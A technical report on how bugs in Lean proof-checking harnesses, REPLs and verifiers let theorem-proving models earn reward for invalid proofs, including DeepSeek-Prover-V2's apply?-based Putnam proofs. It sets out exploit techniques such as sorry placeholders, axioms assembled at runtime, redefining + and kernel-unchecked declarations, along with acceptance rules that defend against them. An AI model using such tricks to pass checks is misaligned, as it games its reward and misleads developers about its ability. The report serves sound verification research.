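# Bugs in proof-checking harnesses, REPLs and sandboxes during prover training

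## What happens between a generated proof and its reward

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq are widely used examples. For several years researchers have trained language models to write such proofs, partly because a proof assistant can check millions of attempts without a human grader. The model receives a reward when the proof assistant accepts its proof, and training makes rewarded behavior more likely.

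Software called the harness runs the proof assistant and computes the reward. It puts the model's text into a file, starts the check, stops it if it runs too long, reads the output and converts that output into a number. The harness's decision on one proof (accepted, rejected or inconclusive) is called the verdict. If the harness has a bug, training still strengthens whatever the harness rewards, whether or not it is a proof.

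### Lean and its kernel

Most of the documented cases concern Lean. Leonardo de Moura launched the project at Microsoft Research in 2013, and the first official version appeared in June 2014. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Introduction*, the goal was to combine the trust that a small logical kernel provides with the convenience of automated tools. The kernel checks finished proofs, and Lean's guarantee depends on it. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is a term of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by confirming that the term has the theorem's type.

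People and models mostly write tactics instead of writing such terms by hand. Tactics are commands that transform the current goal into simpler goals until none remain. Lean's elaborator runs them and builds the complete term. Even a complicated or faulty tactic doesn't endanger the result, because the kernel checks the term it produces. *Type Checking in Lean 4* says this holds only for proofs that are exported from Lean and checked separately. Otherwise, the result also depends on the parser, the elaborator and the rest of Lean, as it does when a harness takes its verdict from a running Lean process.

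### One theorem, from text to reward

AXLE's *verify proof*, the documentation of a proof-checking service from the company Axiom Math, uses as its example the statement that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* for natural numbers. A model asked to prove this might write a single tactic, `rw [Nat.add_comm]`, which rewrites the goal with a known fact about addition.

Lean cannot check that line by itself. The harness adds the statement and an import of Mathlib, the large community library of formal mathematics:

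```lean
import Mathlib

theorem swap_sum (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  rw [Nat.add_comm]
```

Some models write the whole file, including the theorem statement, so the harness has to check that the model has not changed the theorem. AXLE does this by comparing the declarations in the candidate file with those in the official statement, which has a placeholder for the proof.

Lean processes the file one command at a time, in the order described in The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*. The parser turns the text of the theorem into a syntax tree. The elaborator then runs the tactic, which replaces *a* + *b* on the left with *b* + *a*, finds the same expression on both sides and closes the goal. The elaborator now has a complete term, which it passes to the kernel. The kernel checks the term against the statement without relying on how the tactic found it. If the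 check succeeds, Lean adds `swap_sum` to the environment, its record of the definitions and theorems accepted so far, so later commands can use it.

Meanwhile, Lean keeps a log of messages. The Lean Language Reference's *Interacting with Lean* distinguishes three severities: information, warnings (a potential problem) and errors (a definite one). Our correct proof produces no errors, and Lean ends with exit code 0, which programs conventionally use to report success to the operating system. The harness reads the log, the exit code or both, and records a reward of 1. If the model had written `rfl`, a tactic that proves an equation only if both sides are equal by definition, Lean would have logged an error and the harness would have recorded a reward of 0.

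The model could also have written `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The Mathlib Manual's *Control flow* recommends it for stubbing out unfinished parts of an argument. `sorry` uses an axiom, `sorryAx`, which the Lean documentation warns can prove anything. A term built from this axiom has the right type, so the kernel accepts it and the theorem enters the environment. The theorem's presence in the environment is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that it was proved. The only sign in the log is a warning that the declaration uses `sorry`.

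That warning does not change the exit code. In *error out on `sorry`*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, Achim (2023) asked for a way to make Lean fail on such files, since it printed the warning and returned 0. Mac Malone suggested the option `warningAsError`, which turns every warning into an error. Without it, a harness that checks only the exit code would give full reward to the one-word proof `sorry` for any theorem. The command `#print axioms swap_sum` is a more direct test. It lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including `sorryAx` if the theorem or anything it relies on uses it.

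When Lean's elaborator fails on part of a term, it fills the gap with a "synthetic" `sorry`, logs an error and continues, so that the user can see other problems in the same file. According to Lean's *Utilities for creating and recognizing sorry*, a synthetic `sorry` doesn't trigger the usual warning, on the assumption that an error has already been logged. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that passed because the tactic `apply?` had not logged that error.

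These conventions suit a mathematician who wants to finish a proof and reads the warnings, but they suit training less well. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, which need stronger checks, and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones.

### Keeping Lean running

Starting a new Lean process for every proof is slow, mainly because each one must load Mathlib. In *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025), reusing the loaded library saved about 10 seconds per check on average. Most training systems therefore use a REPL (read-eval-print loop), a Lean process that keeps running, takes code or single proof steps, and returns messages.

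Larger systems run many REPLs in parallel. The Kimina Lean Server keeps a pool of them behind a web interface and, as *AXLE* (2026) reports, stores file headers so that it need not load the same imports twice. For each complete proof, it returns a success status, any error messages and whether the proof uses `sorry`. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) used this reply as the reward signal in all its experiments. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) measured a mean elapsed time of 0.164 seconds per proof for Kimina over 10,000 proofs, with 64 Lean workers in parallel. Isabelle and Rocq have comparable servers, which also add code between the kernel and the reward, and the search library *TreeThink* (2026) adds another layer by connecting to all three.

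Reservoir's *A read-eval-print-loop for Lean 4* documents the standard Lean REPL's two modes. In command mode, the harness submits a whole declaration or file, as in the example above, and receives the messages and a number identifying the resulting environment. The next command can start from that environment or any earlier one.

In tactic mode, the harness works step by step. It first submits the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the REPL returns a number for the open goal. The harness then sends `rw [Nat.add_comm]` with that number and receives the list of remaining goals, which is empty for `swap_sum`.

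The two modes match two ways of generating proofs. Some models write an entire proof at once, which requires little communication with Lean. Others propose one tactic at a time and receive the new goals before proposing the next, usually within a tree search over possible tactics. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren et al., 2024) combines the two. Its model writes a whole proof, and if Lean finds an error, the system cuts the text at that point and the model resumes from the last valid state.

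An empty goal list shows that the elaborator has nothing left to do, but not that the kernel has checked the finished term, so careful systems run a separate kernel check. *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes a prover that searches step by step, then writes any proof it finds to a self-contained file and runs that file in command mode to look for kernel errors and unwanted axioms. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) follows a similar rule. Checks during the search may tolerate unfinished parts, but only a fresh check of the completed proof counts as a success.

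### How the reward trains the model

Expert iteration, one of two common training methods, alternates between proving and retraining. The model attempts a large collection of theorems, the harness keeps the proofs that pass, and the developers train the model on those proofs before the next round. Xin and colleagues enlarged their training data in this way, and the Harmonic Team trained Aristotle in the same style on proofs that its search had found. A bad proof that passes the harness therefore becomes an example for the model to imitate.

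Group-based reinforcement learning also learns from failed proofs. The model writes several proofs of the same theorem, the harness scores each one, and training makes proofs that scored above the rest of their group more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Xin and colleagues used a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), with 32 candidate proofs per theorem. Each candidate earned 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. A group with identical scores offers nothing to compare, so they chose about 4,500 theorems that the model could already prove some of the time. Because training compares each proof with the rest of its group, one wrong verdict also changes how much the other 31 proofs affect the model.

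Xin and colleagues described the 0-or-1 reward as accurate but sparse. It is sparse because the theorems are hard, but its accuracy depends on the harness.

### Wrong and missing verdicts

A false accept is a verdict of success on a proof that does not prove the given statement, and a false reject is a verdict of failure on a correct proof. The Lean REPL produced both within a few days in April 2025. Matěj Kripner, a user, pointed out that it accepted proofs of 1 = 0. Morrison (2025), in *request for help on the REPL*, explained that the REPL never sent tactic-mode proofs to the kernel, although it did send whole declarations in command mode, where the errors showed up correctly. Auguste Poiroux added a kernel check to tactic mode, and Morrison merged it on April 10. Later that day Poiroux found that the new version rejected a large class of valid proofs, and a second repair followed.

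A verdict is inconclusive when the check did not finish, for example because it ran out of time or memory or the process crashed, so Lean neither confirmed the proof nor found a mistake in it. Crashes can be rare. They occur in at most about 0.01% of cases according to the documentation of *lean gym*, an early REPL for the previous version of Lean, but at that rate ten million checks could still produce a thousand crashes.

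How often proofs time out depends on the limit that the developers choose. In the experiments of *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), even fairly simple proofs often exceeded a 5-second limit. If the harness scores a timeout as 0, a correct but slow proof becomes a false reject. The interface in LeanDojo's *lean_dojo.interaction.dojo* distinguishes timeouts from failed proofs, with separate flags for timeouts and crashes and a success field that can be true, false or empty. The comparison with Kimina in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* allowed 60 seconds per proof and a second attempt after a timeout.

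### Harness, kernel and statement

A reward can be undeserved even when the harness works as intended, so it helps to distinguish harness bugs from other causes. In the harness bug already described, a file containing `sorry` ends with exit code 0 and the harness records 1. Lean has reported that the proof is incomplete, but the surrounding software has lost that information.

The Lean kernel itself can and did have a soundness bug. Until a repair on July 28, 2026, a malicious program inside a Lean file could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, from which every other theorem follows. *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) attributes the bug to the kernel's incomplete handling of certain nested data types, which bypassed the type checker. The attack worked even against comparator, a tool that builds a suspect proof in a sandbox and then replays it through the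 kernel. A harness with no bugs of its own would still have rewarded the false proof if it relied on the official kernel. Nanoda, an independently written checker, did not have the same bug.

The formal statement can also be wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example from the benchmark FormalMath. The original problem concerns a sequence whose terms, summed over the divisors of *n*, give 2<sup>*n*</sup> for every positive integer *n*, but the Lean version also allows *n* = 0. In Mathlib the number 0 has an empty set of divisors, so the assumption for *n* = 0 becomes 0 = 1, and any conclusion follows from it. A model can use this to produce a valid proof, but the theorem it proves is worthless. The kernel and the harness have both worked correctly, and AXLE's comparison of statements would not catch the error because the official statement is itself faulty.

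Accordingly, developers have to change the harness, upgrade Lean or correct the dataset. This report covers harness bugs, including those that begin in parts of Lean outside the kernel. For example, Lean may fail to produce an error message, but a reward results only if the harness treats the missing message as success. Correct software at one stage does not make up for a fault at another. The AXLE service applies its own tests after Lean has finished, so a sample reply in its *verify proof* shows a negative verdict on a file for which Lean reported no errors or warnings.

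| Stage | Fault it can introduce | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Formal statement | The theorem differs from the intended problem | Valid proof of the wrong theorem |
| Submission | The model's file changes the statement | False accept |
| Submission | The harness loads the wrong library version | False reject |
| Elaboration | A failed step leaves no error message | False accept |
| Kernel check | The finished term never reaches the kernel | False accept |
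| Kernel check | The kernel itself has a soundness bug | Accepted proof of a false theorem |
| Limits | Time or memory runs out, or the process crashes | Inconclusive verdict |
| Output reading | The harness overlooks a `sorry` warning | False accept |
| Scoring | An unfinished check of a correct proof counts as 0 | False reject |

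## Deciding when checker output counts as a proof

After checking a file, Lean gives the harness an exit code, a log of messages and an updated environment, but none of these simply means "proved". Leni Aniva, who develops the Lean interface Pantograph, pointed out in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a forum thread started by Jiang (2025), that Lean has no single message for an incorrect proof either. Developers therefore have to write an acceptance rule that turns Lean's output into a verdict. The rules in use test different things, and each passes some false proofs.

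### Exit codes, messages and source text

The simplest rule is to accept a file if Lean exits with code 0. As the previous section showed, this rule accepts the one-word proof `sorry`. It also doesn't suit a REPL, which has no exit code until it stops.

With a REPL, the harness can apply the same test to the log and accept a proof if no message has the severity "error". `sorry` still passes, because Lean reports it as a warning. Severities can also change when a tool is upgraded. According to Axiom Math's *Axiom Lean Engine*, the AXLE service's `check` tool began on July 1, 2026 to report placeholders, added axioms and unsafe code as warnings instead of errors. A harness that counted only errors could have started accepting such files that day, with no change to its own code.

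Rejecting any file with the warning that a declaration uses `sorry` works only if Lean logs the warning, and sometimes it doesn't. Kurkiewicz (2024), in *not a soundness issue*, posted a proof that 2*n* is divisible by 3 for every natural number *n*, and derived `False` from it. Lean 4.9.0-rc1 accepted both without a warning. Kyle Miller reproduced the problem and ran `#print axioms`, which listed `sorryAx`. One of the tactics had apparently inserted a placeholder without reporting it. The proof was an ordinary induction whose last step established a different statement from the one in the lemma, and the next release candidate of Lean rejected it with an error at that step.

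Wieser (2025), in *sorry warning not shown when Elab.async is disabled*, describes a file in which two theorems both claimed `False` and each hid a `sorry` inside a helper lemma. With parallel elaboration turned off, Lean warned about only the first theorem. Wieser suspected that Lean was reusing the first helper lemma for the second theorem, and Miller explained that Lean looks up saved helper lemmas by their statements and ignores their proofs. A harness that puts several candidates into one file to save time could therefore miss a `sorry` in the later ones.

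Some harnesses search the model's text for the word `sorry`. In Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek-Prover-V2 Reward Functions*, a proof with "sorry" or "admitted" scores between 0.1 and 0.4, while a complete proof scores between 0.5 and 0.9, depending partly on how complex its tactics are. A text search is fast, but it can miss placeholders. A search for "sorry" and "admitted" would miss Lean's `admit` tactic, which is a synonym for `sorry`. Tactics such as `apply?` can also insert a placeholder that appears nowhere in the source. The search also rejects a correct proof if the model wrote "sorry" in a comment.

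A search for forbidden keywords has the same weakness. *AXLE* describes a submission to Math Inc's benchmark FormalQualBench that claimed to prove the Banach–Stone theorem. The file joined the strings "ax" and "iom" while Lean was running, used the result to declare a new axiom, and closed the goal with that axiom. The keyword `axiom` never appeared in the text, and the project built without errors.

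### Axioms, names and types

An axiom check with `#print axioms` examines the finished theorem instead of the log. The Lean documentation counts seven standard axioms, three of which are a normal part of mathematics in Lean:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that is known to have one.
- `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal once a relation has been used to form a quotient.

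The strict rule accepts a theorem only if `#print axioms` lists nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Some harnesses use a much weaker check and only look for `sorryAx`. In *Axioms used by csimp are not reported* (Wieser, 2025), a file declares an axiom called `cheating`, uses it to make Lean's compiler replace 1 with 2, and then "proves" that 1 equals 2 with `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on compiled code. `#print axioms` omits `cheating` and lists only `Lean.ofReduceBool`, the axiom that represents trust in the compiler. The strict rule therefore rejects this proof, but a search for `sorryAx` accepts it.

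Even the strict rule can pass a proof of the wrong theorem. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gave an example that takes two lines. Slightly adapted, it reads:

```lean
local instance : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem bad_sum : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line makes Lean interpret `+` on natural numbers as multiplication. The theorem therefore states that 1 times 0 is 0, which is true and needs no unusual axiom. Rute's version passed a normal build, `#print axioms` and lean4checker, which rechecks a compiled file with the kernel. Lean's commands for displaying a theorem also showed `1 + 0 = 0`, so a person reading their output would not have noticed the changed meaning of `+`.

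To catch this, the harness has to look up the theorem by name and compare its type with that of the official statement, compiled separately. It must compare Lean's internal terms, where the two meanings of `+` differ, because the printed text is the same. *AXLE* describes a similar case, where a file redefines `sqrt` as a function that returns its input and then proves `sqrt 4 = 4`. The service rejects the file because the official statement refers to Mathlib's square root.

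Checking only a theorem's name and type is a weak test, since a theorem proved by `sorry` passes it. Lean code can also add a declaration to the environment with kernel checking switched off. *AXLE* gives an example, taken from lean4checker's tests, in which a file adds a "theorem" of type `False` this way. The theorem depends on no axioms, and AXLE's own verifier accepts it.

Comparing types can also cause false rejects. Rute expected trouble when Lean fills in the implicit parts of a statement differently in two files, even though the results are equal by definition. AXLE can optionally treat such types as equal. Comparing more declarations increases the risk. SafeVerify, another checker, compares every declaration in the official file with the submission. In a test of 1,000 requests, it rejected seven proofs that AXLE accepted, all of which used private helper definitions. Lean includes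 the module name in the internal names of such helpers, so the same helper had a different name in each file.

### The missing axioms in Lean 4.19

In spring 2025, `#print axioms` itself gave a wrong answer. Thomas Zhu noticed it while examining a proof by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and reduced it in Jiang's thread to a few words:

```lean
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type*
  sorry
```

Lean 4.19 logged an error for this theorem, as well as the usual warning about `sorry`, but `#print axioms f` reported that `f` does not depend on any axioms. In Lean 4.18.0, the command correctly listed `sorryAx` for a close variant of the example.

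The fault came from asynchronous elaboration, which lets Lean work on several proofs in parallel. Lean first registers a theorem's name and statement, so that later commands can refer to it, and finishes the proof in the background. Here the finished proof did not match what Lean had registered. Lean sorts types into levels called universes, and Mathlib's notation `Type*` introduces a new, unspecified level. The statement `False` mentions no level, so Lean registered the theorem without level parameters, but the finished proof had one.

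Lean logged this mismatch as an error and kept `f` out of the kernel's record of accepted declarations, but the name remained in the larger record that the elaborator uses. `#print axioms` raised no error because it found `f` in the elaborator's record. It then looked up the dependencies of `f` in the kernel's record, found no entry for `f`, and returned an empty list. When Deming Xu tried to use such a theorem to prove that 1 + 1 = 3, the kernel rejected the attempt because the constant `f` was unknown.

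Participants in the thread disagreed about how serious this was. Patrick Massot called `#print axioms` a convenience command and said the fault had nothing to do with soundness. Zhu replied that people expect the command to be correct, and that earlier claims about formal proofs, including those of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, usually relied on it. Massot was right about the kernel, but a harness that relies on the command to decide whether to accept a proof has the problem Zhu described. In *Checking axioms with leanchecker* (Wieser, 2025), Zhu warned that SafeVerify's axiom check called the same function as `#print axioms` and would also return an empty list for the example.

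A test for errors catches the false theorem `f`, but an axiom check alone accepts it. A bug involving `apply?` in Lean 4.12 and earlier, which the next section examines, had the opposite effect. Lean dropped the theorem without logging an error, and only a command that referred to the theorem by name revealed that it was missing. Zhu therefore recommended using both tests. The table compares four rules on these and the earlier examples. "Accepts" means that the rule wrongly counts the output as a proof.

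| False proof | No errors | No `sorry` warning | Only the three axioms | Expected name and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sorry` | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Axiom declared by generated code | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| `+` redefined as multiplication | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Theorem silently dropped (Lean 4.12 and earlier) | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
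| `Type*` example (Lean 4.19) | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Depends on which record it searches |
| Declaration added without a kernel check | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

### Two open verifiers

DeepSeek published the verifier for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with the model. In Jiang's thread, Huajian Xin, the V1.5 paper's first author, described it as a very straightforward method that relied on warning messages. He expected that V2 used the same mechanism. Xin and colleagues trained V1.5 on feedback from Lean, so the accuracy of the reward depended on Lean logging a message for every incomplete proof. Kurkiewicz's lemma shows that Lean did not always do so, at least in a release candidate of version 4.9, the version on which DeepSeek evaluated both models. Xin had not seen `apply?` in any proof by V1.5, which is evidence against that exploit but doesn't establish that the verifier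 was reliable.

The Kimina Lean Server separates the possible outcomes more clearly. In May 2025 Marco Dos Santos, one of its developers, submitted a DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proof that used `apply?` and posted the three values the server returned. `has_error` was false, `is_valid_no_sorry` was false and `is_valid_with_sorry` was true, which means the file compiled but contained a placeholder. `is_valid_with_sorry` is useful for other purposes, such as testing whether a proof outline compiles, but only `is_valid_no_sorry` is suitable as a reward. A developer who rewarded every proof for which `is_valid_with_sorry` was true, or every proof for which `has_error` was false, would have rewarded this one.

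These fields still depend on what Lean reports. *Kimina Lean Server* (Dos Santos, de Saxcé, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the contents of a reply as Lean's messages, the environment number, the elapsed time and, on request, a tree of proof details. The list includes no axioms and no comparison with an official statement. Rute's redefined `+` produces no error and no placeholder, so it would presumably count as valid without `sorry`. The Lean version also matters. Auguste Poiroux ran another of the `apply?` proofs through the REPL and got the `sorry` warning under Lean 4.18.0 but not under 4.9.0.

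### Lost, late and repeated messages

Even when Lean logs the right messages, they have to reach the harness. Examples in Reservoir's documentation show that the REPL omits the `messages` field from its JSON reply when there is nothing to report, so the full reply to a correct proof can be `{"env": 1}`. The environment number doesn't indicate success, since another reply in the documentation contains both a type error and an environment number. A harness that checks only for errors therefore accepts a proof when the `messages` field is missing, and any fault that loses the messages makes a bad proof look correct.

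Replies can also arrive late. *lean4_jupyter* (Song, 2024) records that in June 2024 a user who called the REPL from a C# program received no replies until the REPL shut down. Malvin Gattinger found that the REPL replied immediately when its output went to a terminal but buffered its replies when the output went to a file, so a developer who tried it by hand would have seen nothing wrong. The user found a fix that made the REPL send each reply at once, and Gattinger submitted it. The first version failed the REPL's test suite because it left out a line break after each reply. Morrison merged the corrected version on July 26. Gattinger did not know how to write an automatic test for the original fault, because the existing tests compared complete inputs with complete outputs and did not check when each reply arrived.

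The same discussion also showed that clients had no agreed way to recognize the end of a reply. Utensil Song's client assumed that a blank line marked it. Another Python client waited for the `env` field, but Song warned that the REPL does not always send it. A client that stops reading too early gets truncated JSON, and one that waits for a missing field hangs until its time limit. If the harness catches the parsing error and continues with an empty list of messages, a rule that looks for errors finds none and accepts the proof.

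Other faults cause false rejects. Song (2024), in *repl messages*, reported that the REPL repeated messages from earlier commands in later replies. For example, one reply to a single-line command included a message about line 2. This happened because the REPL started from the state left by earlier commands and returned the entire message log. If a harness checked each candidate in the environment left by the previous one, an error in one proof would count against the correct proofs that followed. Song fixed the bug with about three lines of code that removed the old messages.

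The harness can also corrupt a proof before Lean reads it. In January 2024 a GitHub user called ohyeat reported that the REPL rejected a Mathlib statement containing 𝓝, the symbol for neighborhoods, with the error "expected token". Python's JSON library had replaced the letter with a pair of escape codes, which the REPL apparently did not turn back into one character. Setting `ensure_ascii=False` in Python solved the problem. During training, the bug would have made correct proofs fail in areas of mathematics that use such letters, and the error would have looked like the model's mistake.

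*AXLE* compared its own service, the Kimina server and a fresh Lean process for each request on 5,000 proofs. All three returned the same verdict on every proof, with 4,708 passes, 287 failures and 5 timeouts, so current servers seem to transmit ordinary results well. However, the comparison tested only whether the files compiled, and its proofs came from a public dataset in which about 94% were already known to compile. It therefore provides little evidence about how servers handle the strange files that a model may produce during training.

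### Requiring evidence of success

A harness can accept a proof because it found no sign of failure or because it found specific evidence of success. Crashes, empty replies, lost warnings and renamed messages all remove signs of failure, so a harness that only checks for failure can accept an invalid proof when any of them occurs. If the harness requires evidence of success, the same faults remove that evidence, and it rejects the proof or returns an inconclusive verdict.

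If a harness treats missing output as "no errors", it can reward arbitrary text even when the only failures are the rare crashes described in the previous section. Requiring evidence that the check succeeded prevents these rewards, though it leaves developers with some inconclusive checks to repeat.

Either approach can use `#print axioms`. If Lean has silently dropped a theorem, the command reports an unknown constant. A harness that searches this output for `sorryAx` finds nothing and accepts the proof, while one that requires a list of axioms for the named theorem rejects it. SafeVerify, as documented on Reservoir, also provides this kind of evidence by reporting how many declarations it found in the official file and in the submission before it gives its result.

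The evidence must not come from code that the model can control. A model's file could print a line that looks like a favorable axiom report. In Rute's thread, Niels Voss pointed out that a Lean file can change how `#print axioms` behaves, and that Lean code can run arbitrary programs on the machine. Having a separate program examine the compiled theorem is therefore safer than adding a command to the end of the model's file and reading the log.

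The following rule combines these tests. It takes the REPL's `reply` and a `report` from a small Lean program that the developers write themselves. That program opens the compiled file in a new process, looks up the theorem in the kernel's record, and returns the theorem's type and axioms.

```text
ALLOWED = {propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound}

judge(reply, report, name, official_type):
  1  if reply is empty or not complete JSON:   return inconclusive
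  2  if reply has no "env" number:             return inconclusive
  3  if any message has severity "error":      return rejected
  4  if report is missing or unreadable:       return inconclusive
  5  if report has no theorem called name:     return rejected
  6  if its type differs from official_type:   return rejected
  7  if it uses an axiom outside ALLOWED:      return rejected
  8  return accepted
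```

Lean also reports some exceeded limits as errors, for example when a proof uses up its heartbeats, Lean's internal units of work. To treat these errors as inconclusive, a harness has to test for them before line 3.

The next table applies the rule to five possible outputs for `swap_sum`, the theorem from the previous section, and compares the results with those of a harness that accepts any output without an error message.

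| Case | REPL reply | Separate report | "No errors" | Rule above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proof | `{"env": 1}` | Present, right type, allowed axioms | Accepted | Accepted (line 8) |
| `sorry` | Warning, `"env": 1` | Present, right type, `sorryAx` | Accepted | Rejected (line 7) |
| Missing theorem | `{"env": 1}` | No theorem called `swap_sum` | Accepted | Rejected (line 5) |
| Kernel error | Error "(kernel) unknown constant", `"env": 1` | Not needed | Rejected | Rejected (line 3) |
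| Empty reply | Nothing | Not needed | Accepted | Inconclusive (line 1) |

The REPL gives the same reply whether a file correctly proves the required theorem or leaves it out. A missing theorem doesn't require a bug in Lean, since the model may have written a valid file that proves something else under another name. A harness can't tell these two cases apart from the REPL's messages without querying the theorem itself.

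Under this rule, the Lean 4.19 example fails at line 3 because of the logged error. If that error message were lost, the example would fail at line 5, because the separate program searches the kernel's record. Rute's redefined `+` fails at line 6, and the hidden axiom from FormalQualBench fails at line 7.

A declaration added with kernel checking switched off still passes every line. Catching it requires running the whole file through the kernel again. *AXLE* skips this step for speed and justifies the choice with the test of 1,000 requests, which found none that wrongly passed its verifier but failed a stricter checker. This evidence is limited, because only 58 of the proofs passed both AXLE and the stricter checker Comparator. If those 58 were a random sample of accepted proofs, finding no false accepts among them would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-accept rate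 of about 5%. The requests also came from AXLE's normal traffic, and *AXLE* recommends an additional strict checker for adversarial code.

Checking a proof again with the same kernel does not help against a bug in that kernel, such as the one repaired in July 2026. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The "disproof" exploited this bug and contained no `sorry`.

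## How a missing error message let DeepSeek-Prover-V2 pass false proofs

At the end of April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a pair of Lean provers with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters. Within a day, readers noticed that some of the published proofs were invalid. Lean 4.9.0 had failed to display an error message, and DeepSeek's harness had apparently accepted the proofs because no error appeared.

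### An unexpected result on PutnamBench

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports results for both models on PutnamBench, a set of 658 university-level competition problems written in Lean. Each model ran in two modes, one in which it reasoned in ordinary language before writing the proof (chain of thought) and one in which it wrote the Lean code directly. A problem counted as solved if any attempt passed, so one false accept among 1,024 attempts was enough. The table gives the number of PutnamBench problems solved and, for comparison, results on ProofNet, a set of textbook exercises.

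| Model and mode | PutnamBench, 32 attempts | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts | ProofNet, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no chain of thought | 11 | 15 | 23 | 24.7% |
| 7B, chain of thought | 9 | 10 | 11 | 29.6% |
| 671B, no chain of thought | 9 | 11 | 16 | 31.2% |
| 671B, chain of thought | 22 | 33 | 49 | 37.1% |

Without chain of thought, the 7B model came last on ProofNet but second on PutnamBench. It solved 23 PutnamBench problems, more than twice as many as it solved with chain of thought. The 671B model solved 16 without chain of thought, though it beat the 7B model in this mode on the paper's other benchmarks, as expected.

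Ren and colleagues presented the result as a skill the model had discovered through reinforcement learning. The 7B model had solved 13 problems that the 671B model had not, raising their combined total from 49 to 62. Its proofs often used `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, which did not appear in the larger model's proofs. Both belong to Mathlib's theory of cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and `Cardinal.toNat` converts a cardinal into a natural number. The paper suggested that this technique helped with problems that need careful handling of cardinalities, and its appendix included two examples.

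The first example is problem A4 from the 2005 Putnam competition. It concerns an *n* × *n* matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are orthogonal to each other. If some *a* × *b* submatrix contains only 1s, one has to show that *ab* ≤ *n*. Slightly shortened, the core of the model's proof reads:

```lean
calc a * b = Cardinal.toNat (a * b) := by simp
     _ ≤ Cardinal.toNat n := by apply?
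     _ = n := by simp
```

The first and last lines only convert numbers to cardinals and back. The middle line contains the whole problem, and the model left it to `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library and suggests lemmas that might apply to the current goal. If a lemma proves the goal outright, `apply?` can use it. Otherwise it lists partial matches and closes the goal with a placeholder so the user can keep working on the rest of the file.

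The proof never uses the fact that the rows are orthogonal, although the claim is false without it. An *n* × *n* matrix of all 1s is a counterexample, because the whole matrix counts as a submatrix and *n*² is greater than *n* for every *n* above 1.

In the second example, problem B4 from 2007, the task is to count the pairs of real polynomials *P* and *Q* for which *P*² + *Q*² = *X*<sup>2*n*</sup> + 1 and *P* has a higher degree than *Q*. The answer is 2<sup>*n*+1</sup>. The model's proof restates this claim several times as an intermediate step, rewrites the innermost copy with `Cardinal.natCast_inj` and then calls `apply?`.

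### From a suspicious tactic to a fault in Lean

On May 1, Wang Jingting pointed out in Jiang's thread that both proofs used `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance. Jason Rute agreed that the first ignored most of its assumptions and asked whether the benchmark statement was wrong or DeepSeek's harness had a bug. Pietro Monticone ran both proofs in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and found them incomplete.

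Auguste Poiroux then checked DeepSeek's released solutions to miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 mostly school-level competition problems, and at first reported no issues. But Monticone had found an `apply?` in one of them, a supposed proof that if *n* nonnegative numbers have the product 1, their sum is at least *n*. Poiroux's check had wrongly accepted this proof, as DeepSeek's had, because Poiroux ran the files through the REPL under Lean 4.9.0 and looked for a `sorry` warning, which did not appear. Deming Xu searched the text of all the released miniF2F solutions and found no other use of `apply?`.

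The participants first suspected the REPL. Poiroux recalled the tactic-mode bug that had let the REPL accept proofs of 1 = 0 a few weeks earlier, but thought DeepSeek had used command mode. He then suspected that command mode was losing the `sorry` warning. But when he ran nearly the same REPL code under Lean 4.9.0 and 4.18.0, the warning was missing only under 4.9.0, which pointed to Lean itself. Thomas Zhu found no warning in a fresh Lean 4.9.0 project either, and Xu got the same result from `lake build`, the standard command for compiling a Lean project.

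Another theory, later ruled out, was that the REPL limited the number of messages it returned and that the suggestions from `apply?` had pushed out the warning. Zhu suspected this because `apply?` can print hundreds of suggestions and the editor VS Code marks at most 500 messages in a file. A test by Monticone seemed to fit the theory, since `apply?` did produce the warning when it was the entire proof of a short statement. But Poiroux checked the REPL and found that it returned every message. The smaller example in Zhu (2025), *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, ruled out the theory, because the warning was still missing when `apply?` printed only 23 suggestions.

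Rute at first thought the model had exploited the bug in `#print axioms`, which Zhu had found while examining the same miniF2F proof. But that bug first appeared in Lean 4.19, and DeepSeek had used 4.9.0. Zhu initially thought it was a coincidence that one proof had led to both bugs. `Type*`, which triggered the axiom bug, appeared in that proof but was absent from the two Putnam proofs. The next day Zhu realized that `Cardinal.toNat` had a similar effect to `Type*`, and withdrew much of what he had said.

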